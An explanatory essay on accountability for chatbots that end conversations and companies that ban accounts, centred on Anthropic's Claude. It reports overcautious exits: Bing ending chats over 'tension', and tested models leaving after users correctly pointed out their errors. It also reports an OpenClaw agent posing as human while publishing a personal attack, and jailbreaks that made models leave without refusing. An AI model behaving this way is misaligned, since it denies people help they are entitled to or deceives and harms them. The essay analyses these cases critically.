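# Accountability when AI systems end conversations and close accounts

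## What it means to answer for an automated decision

Companies that run chatbots, social networks and gig-work platforms use software that can close a chat, lock an account or cut a driver off from work, often before any employee has looked at the case. Accountability for such a decision covers who has to explain it, who they have to explain it to, and what they risk if the explanation is inadequate.

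Two invented cases show different kinds of mistake. Dana has spent an hour asking a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet. When the formula breaks for the fourth time, she types that she is going to burn the office down. A program scores the message as a threat of violence, and her account is closed seconds later. Samir tells a chatbot that he sees no reason to go on. When it replies with a helpline number, he swears at it, and the conversation ends, so he can't send anything more in that chat. Dana's message is a false positive, a harmless message that the system wrongly treats as a violation. Samir's case is harder to label, because he did swear, and a rule against abuse may have worked as intended. The mistake was that nobody had planned for a user who is both abusive and in distress.

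### Restrictions, and what triggers them

A company can restrict a user lightly or severely, and the losses mount quickly towards the severe end.

| Restriction | What the user loses | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer | Rephrase, or ask for something else |
| Warning | Nothing yet, though it may count against the account later | Carry on |
| Ended conversation | One chat thread, with whatever the user had built up in it | Open a new chat on the same account |
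| Suspension | The whole account for a time, often with its old chats, files and paid features | Wait, or appeal (ask the company to look at the decision again) |
| Permanent ban | The whole account for good | Appeal, if the company allows it |

Ending a conversation is a much smaller step than an account ban, whether a suspension or a permanent ban, because the user can open another chat a moment later and complain there. A banned user may have lost the chat history that would show the remark was a joke, and perhaps the login needed to complain to the company. The table is only a rough guide to harm, though, because one chat closed at the wrong time could harm Samir far more than a week without a spreadsheet helper harms Dana.

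An AI model, a separate classifier, a fixed rule or a person can make the decision. The model can do it if its maker has given it the means; Anthropic's Claude, for example, can end some conversations. A classifier is a second program that reads messages and gives each one a score for, say, violence. A score above a threshold that somebody has picked raises an automated flag, a signal that a message or account may break a rule. A fixed rule can act without interpreting messages, for instance by suspending any account that collects three flags in a month. A person can look at a flag and act on it. Companies can also use several of these in sequence. In Dana's case, a classifier raised the flag and a rule turned it into a ban, so "the AI banned her" leaves out the rule.

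The provider is the company that makes and runs the AI model. The operator is the company that offers users a service built on that model, and the two may be the same company. If Samir was using a companion app that runs on another firm's model, the provider trained the model that answered him, while the operator chose to offer it to lonely people at night and wrote the rule about abuse.

### Accountability, blame and liability

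Most writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, superior or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He also denies that transparency is enough, since publishing facts does not oblige any particular forum to examine them. For example, a company can report how many accounts it closed last year without giving Dana anyone to question about the closure of hers.

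Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this to AI. A forum must be able to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction, and Kun sees no accountability without the sanction. He adds a step that others tend to leave out, in which developers update the system, because the point is to protect people from the next error. His example of failure is the Houston school district, which rated teachers with a vendor's secret algorithm and used the ratings in dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software arrived at a rating. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced it. They knew to ask the district for an explanation, but it could not give one because it was in roughly the position of an operator that cannot inspect its provider's product.

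Kun dismisses the idea that customers can do the forum's job by taking their business elsewhere. The idea is even weaker for account bans, because Dana cannot threaten to leave.

Causing a harm is different from answering for it. The classifier's score caused Dana's ban, in that she would still have her account without it, but a classifier cannot justify the ban to anyone or face consequences for it. Answering for a harm is also different from being morally to blame for it, which normally requires that a person knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. The manager who approved the threshold may have tested it carefully, and so deserve no blame, but still owe Dana an explanation.

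Legal liability mostly concerns who has to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on compensation hides other useful parts of responsibility, including answerability. A company could refund Dana's subscription without ever telling her what happened, or explain everything and owe her nothing.

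### The responsibility gap

If blame requires knowledge and control, it is hard to say who is to blame for what learning software does. Matthias explains the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting with ordinary machines. A manual states what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it controls the machine and is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement does not work for a learning machine, because no manual can list behaviour that the machine acquires later. The programmer of a neural network cannot read what it has learned and can only find out by testing it. Some systems learn by trial and error while people are using them, so errors are part of how they work. And people cannot supervise a machine that is faster or better informed than they are. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that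 strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve blame, and blaming someone anyway would be unjust. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where no person seems to have had the knowledge or control that blame requires.

This argument fits Dana's ban fairly well. No engineer wrote a rule that a tired person's joke about arson is a threat. The score resulted from training on many examples, and nobody could have predicted it for her exact sentence. If the company stops training the classifier before releasing it, the part of the argument about learning during use no longer applies, but the part about opacity still does.

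But in another of Matthias's examples, a program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, and its designers have tuned it to miss hardly any cancers, which causes more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best anyone could and cannot justly bear responsibility for a false alarm. Yet somebody decided that a false alarm was the less serious error. A company that sets a threshold for threats makes the same kind of decision, and Dana is one of the people it harms. The decision may well be right, but a person can still explain it and a forum can still question it.

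The general reply to Matthias rests on choices like this one. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, points out that talk of a gap conflates the decision to release machines that nobody fully controls with the decision to accept that nobody answers for them. A society can make the first without the second. Strict liability, under which someone must pay for a harm even without fault, already works this way. Johnson argues that any gap would result from human choices, and that technical complexity alone could never create one.

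In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) identifies the human choices behind an AI system's output. People choose the training goal and the data, a company decides who will use the system and with what safeguards, the user types something, and someone monitors the results or neglects to. Hilbert argues that people remain responsible for these choices even when the output is unpredictable, just as the maker of a die chooses how many faces it has without controlling how it lands. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage, arguing that a system that cannot bear responsibility cannot take any of it away from people.

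Hilbert argues persuasively that people make choices behind automated decisions, but he is less persuasive about identifying the people who made them. He acknowledges several unsolved problems, including how to divide responsibility when many parties build one system and how to prove fault inside an opaque model.

The best recent argument on the other side starts from there. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that leave nobody able to answer, however hard anyone tries. They tested the list on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17 of the conditions present. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used programming library. The agent presented itself as human,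 and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. In Bovens's terms, the angry public was a forum, but there was no actor to answer to it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a formal proof that accountability becomes impossible under specified conditions.

The most important difference between OpenClaw and Dana's case is that Dana knows which company closed her account, and that company has staff, written policies and records. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the problem to the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, so a different arrangement could make accountability possible again. This is close to Johnson's view. The gap therefore looks organisational for ended conversations and account bans. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that because organisations decide whether to deploy a system,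 how much authority it gets and what evidence to keep, they have to build accountability in before the system acts. If nobody recorded the threshold or who approved it, the company won't be able to explain the decision to Dana afterwards, even if it wants to.

Matthias still has a narrower point, that perhaps nobody deserves blame for how a classifier scored one sentence. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), even argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. This view is appealing for a manager who must balance missed threats against bans on people who were joking, and who will wrong somebody either way. But under Bovens's definition, the company still owes an explanation, whether or not anyone is to blame.

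### Where responsibility disappears

Even when people made every relevant choice, an outsider may be unable to find out who they were. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and writes that it leaves outsiders facing "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The term comes from a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. In Dana's case, a contractor labelled the examples that trained the classifier, an engineer set the threshold, a policy team wrote the rule that turns a single flag into a ban, and a product manager switched the system on. Each can truthfully say that their own part was reasonable, and some will have changed jobs since.

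He also describes four ways around the problem. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make its head answer for everyone, hold any member responsible for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Holding any member responsible is rarely fair outside small bodies whose members decide together. Treating the company as one actor is quickest for Dana because she doesn't have to find the engineer, but the company may then compensate her without changing the threshold. Judging individuals by their contributions is the fairest, but it requires a record of who did what.

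Sometimes a forum easily finds a person to hold responsible, but it is the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her leading example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the staff inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the staff were partly to blame because they made things worse, but she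 objects that the headline left out other people, including managers who had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and the designers of a control room that misled the staff.

A content reviewer can easily end up in the same place. Suppose the company has a person check each flag before a ban, but shows that person only Dana's one sentence, without the hour of spreadsheet trouble before it, and allows twenty seconds per case. The reviewer clicks "confirm". If a newspaper picks up the story, the company can truthfully say that a reviewer made a mistake. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who supervise robot swarms in emergencies, warns that a nominal supervisor does not close a responsibility gap, and that requiring one may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) attributes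 the problem to volume, finding that it starts whenever automated decisions outpace people's capacity to check them. Human review is useful only if a person examines the flag or decision and has the power to change the outcome, which a reviewer given twenty seconds and one sentence can hardly do.

Nguyen and colleagues use the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for a structure, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, that absorbs blame so that no one appears answerable. Davies himself is mostly concerned with feedback. A sink cuts the link between the people who make decisions and the people affected by them, so the decision-makers never learn what went wrong. When Dana writes to customer support, the agent sees a code for violence, has no way to reopen the account, and pastes in the policy. Nobody has been rude or broken a rule, but the engineer who could change the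 threshold never hears about her case. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research on firms that shield themselves by presenting AI as objective and free of human influence. The same firm can send ordinary complaints into the sink and point to the reviewer when a complaint reaches the press.

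## Claude's ability to end a conversation

Microsoft gave a chatbot the ability to end a chat two years before Anthropic did. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes two triggers for ending a conversation in Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to its search engine in 2023. One was an automated classifier, and the other was the prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. One version of the prompt told the model to stop responding and end the conversation when it was "in a confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Another told it to disengage gracefully when a user became adversarial.

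"Tension" is broad enough to cover Dana's fourth broken formula and Samir swearing at a helpline number, and the quoted line makes no exception for a user in trouble. Users complained that Bing ended chats too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft mainly used endings to avoid controversial output, in which case closing a chat too early did the company little harm. The user lost the chat whichever trigger was responsible, but the trigger determined whether the person who set the classifier's threshold or the person who wrote "tension" into the prompt would have had to explain it.

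### What happens when Claude ends a chat

Anthropic's version is much narrower. In August 2025 the company announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that the two models could end chats in its consumer apps. The model ends a chat with a tool, a command that it issues and ordinary software carries out. Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, quote the tool's description and summarise the conditions that Opus 4 received with it.

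Suppose a user keeps asking for sexual content involving minors, which is one of Anthropic's examples. Claude refuses and tries to steer the conversation elsewhere. It may use its tool for ending the conversation only after many attempts to redirect have failed, and it has to give the user an explicit warning first. If the requests continue, Claude calls the tool and the software blocks any new message in that conversation. None of these steps requires an employee to act. Claude may also end a conversation if the user asks, but it has to check that the user understands the ending is permanent.

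An exception for people in danger overrides both routes, but it exists in two wordings. In its public post, Anthropic directs Claude not to use the tool when users might be "at imminent risk of harming themselves or others". The conditions for Opus 4, as summarized by Ensign and colleagues, are broader and rule out its use in any case of potential self-harm, suicide, a mental health crisis or violent harm. Samir has said he sees no reason to go on but has mentioned no plan or time, so readers could disagree about whether the risk is imminent. "Potential self-harm" plainly covers him. It is better for the model to have the broader wording and the public the narrower one than the reverse. But anyone outside the company checking his case would probably start from the published wording, and could conclude that the model had done nothing wrong.

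If a classifier mistakes Dana's remark about burning down the office for a threat, it has a reason to close her account. If a model makes the same mistake, the broader wording of the exception gives it a reason to keep talking to her. The same misreading can therefore lead to her losing the account or have no effect on her, depending on an instruction that somebody wrote.

After Claude ends a chat, the user can start a new one immediately, and other chats on the account are unaffected. The user can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic added this option so that people would not lose long-running conversations. Dana could return to the message before her outburst with her spreadsheet work intact. Users can also rate Claude's last message with a thumbs up or down or press a "Give feedback" button, and Anthropic encourages them to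 do so when an ending surprises them.

### A reason that concerns the model

Anthropic developed this feature mainly to protect Claude's welfare, in case Claude has interests that can go well or badly, whereas companies usually justify restrictions by the harm a user might do to other people. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic studied the model's behaviour and its self-reported preferences. It found that the model was consistently averse to harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" with real users who wanted harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when given the ability. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and presents the feature as a precaution with few drawbacks in case it does.

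The evidence is thin for this purpose because Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and a model with that training could show all three patterns whether or not it felt anything. Later estimates don't settle much either. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated a 15 to 20 per cent chance that it was conscious, and that Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the study of models leaving chats, had estimated 15 per cent in 2025. A model's estimate about itself is weak evidence because its training shaped the answer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

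Someone who doubts all of this could still accept the feature if it does users almost no harm. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice it. But the harm depends on how often Claude ends a chat that somebody needed, and Goa writes that the company has published no figures on how often Claude uses the tool at all. Anthropic does count the accounts it bans, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Without a similar count of ended chats, and some estimate of how many were ended by mistake, outsiders cannot check the claim that the feature does little harm.

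It isn't easy to establish which models have the tool now. The 2025 post named Opus 4 and 4.1. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, from November 2026, says that ending the chat will remain the primary response to abuse on Claude.ai and on Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but doesn't list the models that can do it.

### How often models leave when they can

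The best public evidence on how models use an exit comes from experiments by Ensign and colleagues, who call leaving "bailing". They used real conversations from two collections. WildChat holds about a million chats that people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for free access, of which the researchers used a quarter to save money. ShareGPT holds about 95,000 chats from a site where people shared their ChatGPT logs. After each user message, the researchers had the model they were testing write the next reply, with the option to leave, and they recorded the percentage of chats in which it left at least once. They ran this part of the experiments on three openly available models, from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, so it did not measure Claude directly.

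The researchers gave the model three ways to leave a conversation. In some runs, they gave it a tool to call, as Anthropic does. In others, it could leave by writing a specific string. In the rest, they interrupted the chat with a temporary message asking the model whether it wanted to stay or leave.

Models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the chats, depending on the model and the kind of exit. The true figures are probably lower. Models leave more readily when another model wrote the earlier replies, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain, and this may have inflated the rates by up to four times. The outright question also had a false-positive rate of 22 per cent. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to between 0.06 and 7 per cent.

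Part of that range comes from design choices that have nothing to do with the user. When a model was asked outright whether to continue or leave, its answer could depend on which option came first. The tool produced few false exits, but Ensign and colleagues list as a drawback that a model may forget about it in a long conversation. This could be serious for Anthropic because the tool is a last resort, used late in a conversation after many failed attempts at redirection. A model that forgets the tool is only exposed to more abuse. It would be worse if the model remembered the tool but forgot the conditions on its use, including the one that protects Samir.

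To find out why models leave conversations, the researchers examined all 8,319 WildChat conversations that the Qwen model had left. As expected, some involved harmful requests, abusive users, or topics that might embarrass a company. Others involved disgusting subjects, requests for role play, or users who insisted that they were the assistant. Most relevant to Dana, the model sometimes left after a user had corrected a mistake. In some of these cases the user was right, and Qwen acknowledged the error, expressed doubt that it could give accurate information, and left. A user who has just pointed out a broken formula for the fourth time has done nothing wrong, and is the person who most needs the conversation to continue.

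The researchers then used these situations to build a test called BailBench, with ten messages for each of 163 categories, and ran it on many more models, including commercial ones. The median rate of leaving was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for open models. These rates are a poor guide to how Claude behaves in its own app, because each BailBench conversation is a single message, which cannot show persistent abuse, and the models did not have Anthropic's instruction to treat leaving as a last resort.

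Leaving a conversation is different from refusing a request, a more useful result for anyone responsible for such a feature. In up to 13 per cent of the real conversations, a model left without a corresponding refusal. Jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, made two Qwen models refuse less and leave more. On BailBench, jailbroken models left without refusing in as many as 34 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent or less normally. Across many models, refusal rates did not appear to predict leaving rates. A company that has carefully tested when its model refuses therefore knows little about when the model will close a chat, and needs to test that separately.

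### The rule against cruelty

For its first year, the tool was not backed by a specific rule. Anthropic added one in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October and effective from 12 November. The *Usage Policy* now forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This rule comes last in a list that otherwise deals mostly with harm to people, such as promoting suicide or organising harassment. The policy does not define any of the rule's terms.

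Anthropic's announcement sets out the limits of the rule. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as reserving it for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with "no discernible purpose". Goa gives the full list of exceptions as "common versions of user frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research". The list is sensible, but it belongs in the policy, which is part of the contract between the user and the company under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). A user arguing that a torture scene was fiction would find the rule in the contract but the exception only in a news post. A court or regulator might well read the two together, but copying the sentence that lists the exceptions into the policy would remove the doubt.

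The rule also changes what it means when Claude ends a chat. In 2025 the company was testing a precaution on the model's behalf, so an ended chat did not imply any particular wrongdoing by the user. Now it can be the penalty for breaking a rule, so a user whose chat is ended by mistake has a stronger claim to an explanation.

Press coverage focused on whether software deserves this protection, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported a backlash. The more practical problem for users is that the model, which is the target of the insults, also decides during the chat whether they are cruel or something the company says it will tolerate. It has to infer the user's purpose mostly from the conversation. A novelist may never mention the novel, and a researcher testing how a model handles insults could spoil the experiment by announcing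 it.

The findings of Ensign and colleagues suggest where mistakes are likely. Models in their study sometimes left when a user asked for role play, perhaps because so many jailbreaks use it. This could affect people writing dark fiction with a chatbot, since much of it is role play. Their sample message for an abusive user is "I hate you dumb AI you don't know anything." Sent once, after a string of wrong answers, such a message is a very common expression of frustration. The word "sustained" should protect the person who sends it once, but it is less clear how it applies to somebody who sends ten such messages in an evening because the model has failed ten times.

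The exception for testing is also complicated, because Anthropic's policy elsewhere forbids jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. A tester can therefore be exempt from the cruelty rule and still violate the ban on jailbreaking. Jailbreak prompts also made models in the study more likely to leave.

Anthropic's Safeguards Team, which detects violations and enforces the policy, can also judge a case. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users for cruelty. Anthropic names a mild penalty as the main one, but in a general sentence that covers every rule in the policy, it also reserves the right to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate a user whom it merely suspects of a violation.

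### The people behind an ending

Anthropic describes what happens "when Claude chooses to end a conversation". That wording is natural for a feature meant for the model's benefit, but it suggests that the model is the one to ask for an explanation, and the model can't face any consequences. Bovens's simplest solution to the problem of many hands works well here. The consumer's contract is with Anthropic, PBC, which wrote the instruction, trained the model and runs the app, so it is both provider and operator. The company owes the explanation and can't pass the question to a supplier the way the Houston school district could.

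At least four groups of people inside the company made relevant decisions, and Samir's case shows that they could answer very different questions. If Claude closes his chat, the people who wrote the instruction can show that it forbids this, at least in its broader wording, and explain why the public post has a narrower one. If the instruction was sound, the model either failed to recognise his distress or failed to follow the rule, and the people who trained it are then the ones to ask.

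Their answer will be less satisfying. Ensign and colleagues say that, in training, developers do not intentionally or directly select for the tendency to leave chats. Nobody at Anthropic may have wanted the model to treat a swearing, despairing man as merely abusive, and nobody may be able to say why it did. Matthias's argument still holds on this narrow point, and nothing Anthropic has published answers it for a single misjudged chat.

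The opacity of neural networks is a weaker defence for the people who approved the release. They knew from the company's own tests that the model tended to end harmful conversations, and they knew enough about the danger to include an exception. They can say whether anybody tested the tool on users who were both abusive and in distress, how often it ended conversations it should not have, and what error rate they were willing to accept. An approver with good answers may deserve no blame for Samir's chat, but one who never asked for the test made a mistake unrelated to the model's opacity. Anthropic candidly calls the feature an "ongoing experiment", but an experiment on the public needs somebody to decide when the results are bad enough to stop it.

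The last group is the people who read the feedback, and the others learn of a problem only if these readers report it. If forty users report that Claude closed a chat after they corrected its arithmetic, somebody has to notice the pattern and tell whoever can change the instruction or the training. Kun counts correcting such problems as part of accountability.

Responsibility is divided differently when another company builds a service on Claude. Anthropic applies its usage policy to the end users of such services, so the rule on cruelty also binds Samir in a companion app, but the operator may set its own penalty. Ensign and colleagues mention Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, whose makers gave the model a tool to block a user for any period it chooses, including permanently. The model tends to block users permanently only for abuse or serious breaches of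 the terms. Auren's makers are accountable for enabling the model to ban accounts, while Anthropic is accountable at most for how well Claude judges abuse.

Anthropic requires more human oversight from some of its customers than it promises its own users when Claude ends a conversation. Under the *Usage Policy*, anyone who uses Claude to recommend suspending a worker or expelling a student must have a qualified person review the recommendation. That person must have the authority to change it and remains responsible for the decision. The policy doesn't require this review when Claude ends a chat, and most ended chats don't need it, because losing a chat matters far less than losing a job.

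### Whether a feedback button is an appeal

An appeal is only worth making if somebody can reverse the decision. Anthropic invites feedback on surprising endings and says it will keep refining its approach. It does not promise that a person will read a given report, that the user will get a reply, or that anyone will reopen the chat. The *Usage Policy* gives an email address and a thumbs-down button for reporting outputs that are inaccurate, biased or harmful, but doesn't mention appeals. By that standard, the button is a way of collecting data, which may well improve the feature for later users but gives the current user no right to an answer.

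Most people hardly need a formal appeal, because they can undo the ending themselves. A user can edit one message and be back at work within a minute, which is faster than even a very good appeals department. A company that offers this option can fairly argue that a formal appeal for every closed thread would waste reviewers' time when they have more serious cases to read.

The argument fails for Samir because it depends on the user having the patience to look for the edit button. A person in his state who has just watched the chat close may leave. No appeal would reach him in time either. Only prevention helps, and that requires a working exception backed by a crisis protocol that does more than keep the chat open. He or his family could still use an explanation afterwards, but a thumbs-down on the last message is a poor way to ask for one.

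Users also can't correct the company's records themselves. If the model closes a chat for cruelty when the user was in fact writing a play, the user can continue the play in a new branch, but the judgement of cruelty remains. It is unclear whether that judgement can affect the user later. Anthropic assures users that a real-time block on an output "does not by itself indicate a violation", but the policy doesn't say the same about ended conversations. If ended conversations can count towards a suspension, the user needs a person to review the chat before the account is at risk.

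## Anthropic's account bans and how often such judgments are wrong

Account bans are easier to study than ended chats because Anthropic publishes figures on them every six months. In the latest figures, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The last two columns of the table are ratios of the company's rounded numbers.

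| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

About one appeal in thirty succeeded during 2025, and more than one in ten did in the first half of 2026. The share of bans that led to an appeal barely changed between the last two periods. These rates are approximate, both because of rounding and because Anthropic doesn't explain whether it matches appeals to the bans that caused them. A user banned in December may appeal in January and get an answer in March.

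### Why bans rose eightfold

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump and does not break the bans down by cause. Its description of what it bans people for widened before the jump, so the change does not explain it. Anthropic described the bans of late 2024 and early 2025 as enforcement of its Usage Policy alone. In its figures for late 2025, it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. This makes it risky to compare the two halves of 2025. The description then stayed the same while bans rose eightfold.

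Growth probably explains part of the increase in bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the number of users also grew eightfold and their behavior didn't change, there would be about eight times as many bans. But revenue is a poor measure of the number of users, because one large business can pay more than thousands of individuals and free accounts pay nothing. Growth alone also doesn't explain why appeals succeed three times as often.

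Fake accounts are another likely cause. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so resellers there open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Some of their customers are AI companies that want to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies and described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic bans one of these accounts, the reseller opens another. Because the total counts accounts rather than people, a single reseller can add thousands to it.

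But the campaigns that Anthropic has described are far too small to account for millions of bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds several more, including two pools of accounts that Alibaba used, one of them with nearly 5,000 accounts, and a network of 5,380 accounts linked to Moonshot, another Chinese AI company. The numbers that Anthropic gives for such campaigns in the two documents add up to fewer than 60,000 accounts, about half of one per cent of the bans in early 2026. The wider resale trade may be much bigger. Anthropic can also make users prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check but doesn't say how many.

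The share of bans leading to an appeal stayed at about 3.5 per cent. It should have dropped sharply if nearly all the additional bans had hit throwaway accounts whose owners just open new ones. Either fraudsters appeal about as readily as everyone else, which is possible because filling in a form takes little effort, or many of the additional bans hit people who wanted their accounts back. The higher success rate of appeals fits the second explanation better, though Anthropic may instead have become more lenient in deciding appeals.

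Some paying customers say Anthropic banned them by mistake. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in January developers on plans costing $100 to $200 a month lost access in a dispute over third-party tools. One user complained that, just after he renewed for twelve months, Anthropic banned him for using Claude to write a small Mac program that tracked his usage. This is only his account, and such disputes can hardly explain millions of bans, but a mistake like his would have nothing to do with abusive language.

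According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors that in August and September 2026 it had expanded its systems for detecting and restricting violators. The expansion came too late to affect the figures for January to June, but it could raise the next set of figures.

### How many of the bans were wrong

The 42,000 overturned bans are the closest thing to a confirmed count of mistakes. They amount to 0.37 per cent of all bans in the period, or about one in 270. This is an approximate minimum for the number of wrongful bans, since reviewers may sometimes be lenient and restore the account of a user who did break a rule.

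The published figures don't show how far the true number is above this floor. Applying the 10.6 per cent success rate to all 11.4 million bans, which gives 1.2 million mistakes, would be right only if the people who appealed were a random sample of everyone banned and reviewers never erred. Someone who knows that a ban is a mistake has more reason to appeal than a reseller with 20,000 accounts, so this estimate may be far too high. But some innocent users never find the form or move to a competitor instead, and reviewers can reject good appeals, both of which push the true number up. If only one in a hundred of the 11 million uncontested bans was wrong, that would add 110,000 mistakes to the 42,000.

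The quality of the reviews matters just as much. A reviewer who sees only the signals that led to the ban, and not the chat itself, will tend to confirm it. A low overturn rate can therefore mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were poor, and a company could lower its overturn rate by reviewing badly. Likewise, the rise to 10.6 per cent could mean that Anthropic started banning people more carelessly or that it started reading their appeals more carefully.

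Anthropic could estimate its rate of wrongful bans with a modest audit. Reviewers would take 1,000 bans at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and judge each again from the full record. Unlabelled accounts in good standing would be mixed in so that reviewers couldn't assume every case was a ban. If they found 20 wrongful bans, the estimate would be 2 per cent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. For early 2026, that would mean roughly 230,000 wrongful bans, give or take 100,000. The reviewers would make mistakes too, but having two people judge each case separately would show how often they disagree.

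An audit of bans would still not count the violators the company never caught. Their number matters because most ways of banning fewer innocent people also let more violators through.

### Why most flags can be false

Anthropic uses Claude to police Claude's users. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview of how the company moderates Claude.ai in Europe, explains that its classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training. Several can monitor the same conversation in real time, each for a particular kind of harm. For known images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic instead compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with a database. Deciding whether Dana's remark was a threat depends almost entirely on judging what Dana meant, which fingerprint matching does not require.

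The overview gives no error rates for the classifiers. The European Union's reporting template, however, requires companies to state what proportion of decisions they automated and to supply indicators of accuracy, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Anthropic submitted completed templates with its overview, but they cover only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The company cautions that the format doesn't always suit a service like its own.

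An error rate can also mislead unless it comes with the number of real violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot and that 1 in 10,000 is abusive, which makes 1,000. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 950 abusive conversations and about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags are right. The company could still truthfully advertise that the classifier handles 99.9 per cent of harmless conversations correctly.

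The company has two obvious remedies. The first is to raise the threshold for a flag. Suppose the classifier then catches 70 per cent of the abuse and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless conversations. The second is to keep the threshold and add another check that reads the whole conversation. Suppose this check confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones. The last row of the table shows the result if the added check makes the same mistake as the classifier on many jokes and confirms half of the false flags.

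| Arrangement | Abusive conversations caught | Abusive conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 950 | 50 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 41% |
| Good second check | 855 | 145 | 500 | 63% |
| Second check with the same blind spots | 855 | 145 | 5,000 | 15% |

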